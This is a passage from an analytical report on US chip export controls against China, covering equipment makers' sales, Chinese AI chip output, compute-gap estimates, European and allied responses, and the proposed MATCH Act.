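The lost sales that Kleinhans feared have not so far led to a collapse in revenue. The three leading American equipment makers sold more than $20 billion worth of machines to China in 2024, and China provided about 40 per cent of every major equipment maker's revenue, up from the roughly 30 per cent that Kleinhans cited in 2022. At the ratios of research spending to revenue that he uses, $20 billion in sales would support $2 billion to $3 billion of research a year. McGuire's proposed ban would put much of that at risk.

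Equipment companies told CSIS that their sales in China were growing, but much more slowly than if Chinese customers were not designing out their products. Some of the lost business went to suppliers in other countries, according to a European Commission study discussed in Klement's *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (2026). *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) cites a 2026 US-China Business Council survey in which 82 per cent of firms waiting for export licences said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. These firms want faster licences, so the figure is better evidence of their worries than of actual losses. *Balancing the Ledger* describes damage to research as a long-term risk and reports no measured decline.

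Charles Wessner of CSIS takes a position close to Kleinhans's. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, published in September, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that Washington should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. He also co-wrote the March article on Chinese substitution, so his conclusion is not independent support for the earlier CSIS work. That article also shows how far the United States is from sustaining such investment. China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into its chip industry since 2014, while the 2022 US chip law authorised about $52.7 billion and most of its research programme is now on hold.

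### Chinese AI chips in 2026

The market research firm TrendForce projects that Chinese suppliers will hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026. CSIS reports that Alibaba has delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E accelerators, which are said to be comparable to Nvidia's H20, and that at least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips. But a large share is easier to win when the US and Chinese governments both restrict the competition. Chinese foundries also didn't make all of these companies' earlier chips. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to manufacture 2 million chip components for its Ascend accelerators, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*.

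Total computing power is a better measure of whether the controls work. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how many times more AI computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. It compares a looser policy, which lets Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies, with a strict one, which ends H200 sales and cracks down on remote access and smuggling.

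| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given level of Chinese output, stricter controls leave the United States further ahead, which supports McGuire. But Kleinhans objects that the controls themselves help raise Chinese output. If stricter controls turned slow growth in Chinese output into fast growth, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under the looser policy with slow growth. The United States would still have had a much larger lead in 2027. How much that earlier lead matters depends on whether AI that can build its own successors would give the leading country a decisive advantage or only a gradual one, which Rhodium leaves open.

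## What do the controls mean for Europe and other US allies?

US export controls can change an allied government's decisions without binding that government. In September 2020, Kleinhans gave the example of Britain, which had recently excluded Huawei from its 5G networks. When MERICS asked whether London had changed course because of pressure from Washington, he said it had, but that the pressure had fallen on Huawei rather than directly on London. The US rules had put Huawei's chip supply in doubt, so London could no longer count on Huawei's equipment. This was his interpretation as an outside analyst, and he did not cite the British government's own reasons.

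The German debate at the time was about whether Huawei and its products were trustworthy. A draft German law would have required network operators to obtain a "declaration of trustworthiness" from their suppliers. Such a declaration does not help if an honest supplier can no longer get chips. Kleinhans doubted that the tighter US rules would change the German position, and he regretted that Berlin had not yet decided for or against Huawei.

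He also distinguished a technology war, which diplomacy can end, from a lasting technology rivalry, in which he said Europe needs rules and a clear position of its own towards both sides. Most of his later criticism of European governments follows from this.

### Which European companies did the October 2022 rules affect?

In November 2022, Kleinhans told Higgelke that the new rules would have little or no direct effect on Europe's main chip manufacturers, Infineon, STMicroelectronics, NXP and Bosch. Infineon said the same, explaining that the rules were aimed at supercomputers, which it did not make.

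Equipment makers were more exposed, though not equally. The Dutch company ASM International expected the rules to affect about 40 per cent of its sales in China, which had provided about 16 per cent of its revenue in the previous quarter, so about 6.4 per cent of its total revenue was at risk. The actual loss could be smaller, because some of the affected sales might still receive a licence. Aixtron, a German equipment maker, seemed to face little or no effect. ASML expected a small effect, mainly on spare parts shipped from the United States and on maintenance by employees with American passports.

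Some companies expected the rules to affect them through their customers. TDK, a Japanese maker of electronic components, thought that customers with factories in China might run short of chips, cut production and order fewer TDK parts. Murata, another Japanese component maker, was already building separate supply chains for the American and Chinese markets.

Kleinhans warned that even companies with few restricted sales would face much more compliance work. They would have to find out which of their products fell under US rules and who the final customers in China were. They would also have to consider how hiring American staff or joining a research partnership with the United States might affect their business in China. At ASML, for example, an American engineer might need a licence to service a machine in a Chinese fab, while a Dutch colleague would not.

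### Europe in "reaction mode"

In the same interview, Kleinhans complained mainly about governments. He said Europe was "in reaction mode" because the United States was defining what was possible in the Chinese chip market. Neither Germany nor Europe as a whole had set "red lines" for transferring chip technology to China. He urged European companies to lobby their governments for a clear position.

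In his 2024 interface paper, Kleinhans traced the problem to the lack of a strategy. The EU's most prominent goal for chips was to reach 20 per cent of world production by 2030. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, had proposed that figure in July 2020, well before there were signs of a global chip shortage. Supporters of new factories later cited an industry report that put Europe's share of world capacity in the 1990s at 44 per cent. Kleinhans called the report's data selective and said Europe's share had not exceeded 15 per cent in the previous 40 years.

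Kleinhans preferred Japan's goal of making its companies indispensable to the rest of the world, so that other countries find it harder to coerce Japan. A state-backed Japanese fund bought JSR, a leading supplier of photoresists, to strengthen Japan's position in chip materials. Europe has comparable strengths in equipment and chemicals. He wanted governments to ask how to keep the world dependent on these suppliers, as well as how to reduce Europe's own dependence.

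He also thought Europe had too few officials to develop a position. By August 2023, more than 140 people worked in the US Commerce Department's CHIPS for America office. The 2022 US chip law let the department spend up to 2 per cent of the law's funding, or about $1 billion, on staff and expenses. Kleinhans counted "two handfuls" of people working full time on chips in the European Commission department responsible for them. They were running the EU's chip programmes and its partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and were also supposed to assess security risks.

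The comparison exaggerates the gap in export controls, because the CHIPS office was set up to carry out the subsidy law, while the Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. But it supports his broader point that the United States had paid for expertise and most European governments had not. He wrote that Germany was likely to give more than €20 billion to a handful of factory projects without a single page of chip strategy.

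Kleinhans recommended that each EU member state take four steps. It should first map the strengths and weaknesses of its own chip industry, including suppliers, because the Commission lacked the resources to do this in enough detail. It should then decide why it supports the industry and what it wants to achieve. It should also employ enough officials who work only on chips. Finally, it should start small by exchanging information with a few governments that have similar interests.

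The paper does not say where Europe's red lines should be. Kleinhans expected national goals to differ, because the Netherlands has equipment makers but no major chip factories, while Germany, France and Italy have substantial production. Clearer national goals might therefore expose disagreements as easily as produce a common policy. He thought governments had to know their own goals before they could negotiate usefully with one another or with Washington.

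### What can allied governments legally do?

In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a CSIS report on the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, Allen and Goldston (2025) found that allies have fewer legal tools than the United States but can generally restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment if they choose to. This weakens one possible excuse for European passivity, that governments lack the legal means to act.

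| What the control restricts | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Yes | Yes, including goods outside international agreements |
| Sales to named customers | Entity List | Narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan; the EU has to use sanctions |
| Otherwise unrestricted goods for a particular use | Covers advanced chip production in China | Mainly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
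| Help from citizens and companies | Covers advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction only |
| Goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent |

South Korea and Taiwan also use laws outside their export control systems to stop companies from passing chip technology to China.

Most allied controls grew out of international agreements. The main one for goods with both civilian and military uses is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members. Adding an item requires every member's consent, including Russia's, and can take up to three years. The arrangement also rules out controls directed at a particular country. It therefore doesn't suit US policy, which targets China and moves faster than the arrangement allows.

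National governments can impose their own export controls. EU law lets member states restrict exports of goods that are not on the EU's control list for reasons of public security, and the Dutch government used this power for chipmaking equipment in June 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that year under a 1949 law. The EU cannot order its members to impose such controls on chip technology, which supports Kleinhans's decision to address his advice to national governments.

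The Dutch and Japanese controls were weaker than the American ones. They did not stop Dutch and Japanese citizens from helping advanced Chinese factories, did not single out Chinese chip companies and did not cover supplies to China's own equipment makers. Japan also did not start from a presumption of denial.

They also did not cover goods made abroad, which can be a serious weakness. When Japan tightened controls on exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries.

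Another problem was that Chinese companies stockpiled equipment before the controls took effect. The two governments announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

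Allen and Goldston conclude that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain the allies' hesitation. They leave open whether the remaining hesitation was due to poor American diplomacy or to a lack of political will. Chinese pressure may also have contributed. China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned that his country "won't just swallow this".

### Did European suppliers gain from the American controls?

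Kleinhans described the October 2022 rules as a burden on European equipment makers, but trade data suggest that many of them sold more to China afterwards. In *Throwing sand in the chips* (2026), the economists Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied monthly exports of 32 types of chip-related products from January 2017 to August 2024. The exporters were the United States, the EU, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

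The analysis covers four rounds of US controls, from June 2020 to the October 2023 rules, which took effect that November. It excludes Entity List measures, such as those against Huawei.

The study compares European exports of restricted types of machines to China with sales of the same products to other countries, and with sales to China of chip-related products that the US did not restrict. A before-and-after comparison alone would be misleading, because exports of a restricted machine to China could also rise if European manufacturers were producing more of it, or if China were buying more chip-related goods of every kind. The study attributes the remaining difference to the controls.

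By this measure, US chip exports to China fell by about 22 per cent, although the estimate is only weakly statistically significant. Equipment exports from the other six economies rose by 66 per cent on average, or roughly $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the EU, 94 per cent for Singapore and 65 per cent for Japan. Taiwan's equipment exports fell by 38 per cent and its chip exports by 26 per cent, which the economists attribute to its close ties with the American chip industry.

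Bonnet and colleagues convert these changes into equivalent export taxes and subsidies, assuming that a 1 per cent export tax reduces exports by 5 per cent. The fall in US chip exports is then equivalent to a 4.3 per cent tax (21.6 ÷ 5), and the rise in other countries' equipment exports is equivalent to a 13.2 per cent subsidy (66.2 ÷ 5).

The 66 per cent figure is probably a high estimate. The method cannot fully separate the effect of the controls from a rise in Chinese demand for the specific types of machine that the US restricted, and China was subsidising new factories throughout the period. When the economists allowed for changes in Chinese demand within broader product groups, the increase fell to about 37 per cent, which is still large and statistically significant.

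Fear of future controls also explains part of the rise. The effect on equipment exports became strong about eight months after a new round of controls. For the October 2022 rules, that was the middle of 2023, when Chinese factories were stockpiling. But the October 2023 rules had a larger effect than the October 2022 rules, 74 per cent compared with 28 per cent, although the Dutch and Japanese controls were already in force by then. The economists suggest that Chinese buyers expected those controls to become stricter.

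The research summarized in *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (2026) found no significant fall in American equipment exports to China, so European and Japanese companies did not simply take over lost American sales. China bought more machines overall, and the American share of its market shrank. The summary's claim that unilateral controls may redirect supply chains instead of constraining them is therefore only partly right for equipment.

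The study shows that the controls brought European equipment makers new business as well as compliance costs. It does not show how much the extra machines helped China make advanced chips, because it covers exports only in the short term and does not distinguish advanced machines from older ones within a product category.

### The December 2024 rule and the MATCH Act

In December 2024 the US government extended its controls on equipment made abroad. According to Allen and Goldston, the new version of the foreign direct product rule covered specified foreign machines if they contained any "U.S.-origin" chips. It counted a chip as American if a factory had used American machines to make it, which is true of practically every chip. The rule covered South Korean equipment even when it was shipped directly from South Korea, though the country could later gain an exemption by adopting equivalent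 controls.

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would apply the same kind of pressure to the Netherlands and Japan. Allies with large chip industries would have 150 days to align their controls on China with Washington's, as Stan explains in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026). If they did not, the United States would restrict their equipment makers itself.

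The bill would extend restrictions to the sale and servicing of ASML's older lithography machines, known as immersion deep ultraviolet machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (October 2026) put the sales ASML could lose at up to $9 billion. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year, a much larger exposure than it described in 2022.

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that negotiators in Congress have since softened the servicing terms. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the plan needed from congressional leaders. As of 4 December, Congress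 had not passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years.

The Dutch government lobbied against the MATCH Act in June 2026, arguing that export controls are a matter of national sovereignty. Its language has since sharpened, with trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma telling parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far" and that the Netherlands would "not simply be told what to do". If the bill becomes law, he plans to ask Washington not to enforce it, work with the EU to limit its effects, and consider countermeasures, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters.

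Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report based on Politico. Germany has its own stake because two of ASML's key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Maros Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, said after the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

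Sefcovic also said that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". Sales that comply with Dutch law do not count as leakage by European standards, but McGuire objects that the law allows them.

This is a more united European response than Kleinhans found in 2022 or 2024, but it is still a reaction to an American proposal. The ministers' statements address who should decide on European exports, but not which technologies China should be able to buy. The Netherlands has controlled exports of some of ASML's advanced machines since 2023 and has tightened those controls several times, but it adopted them under American pressure. If the bill passes, the Dutch government will have 150 days to decide whether to change them again.
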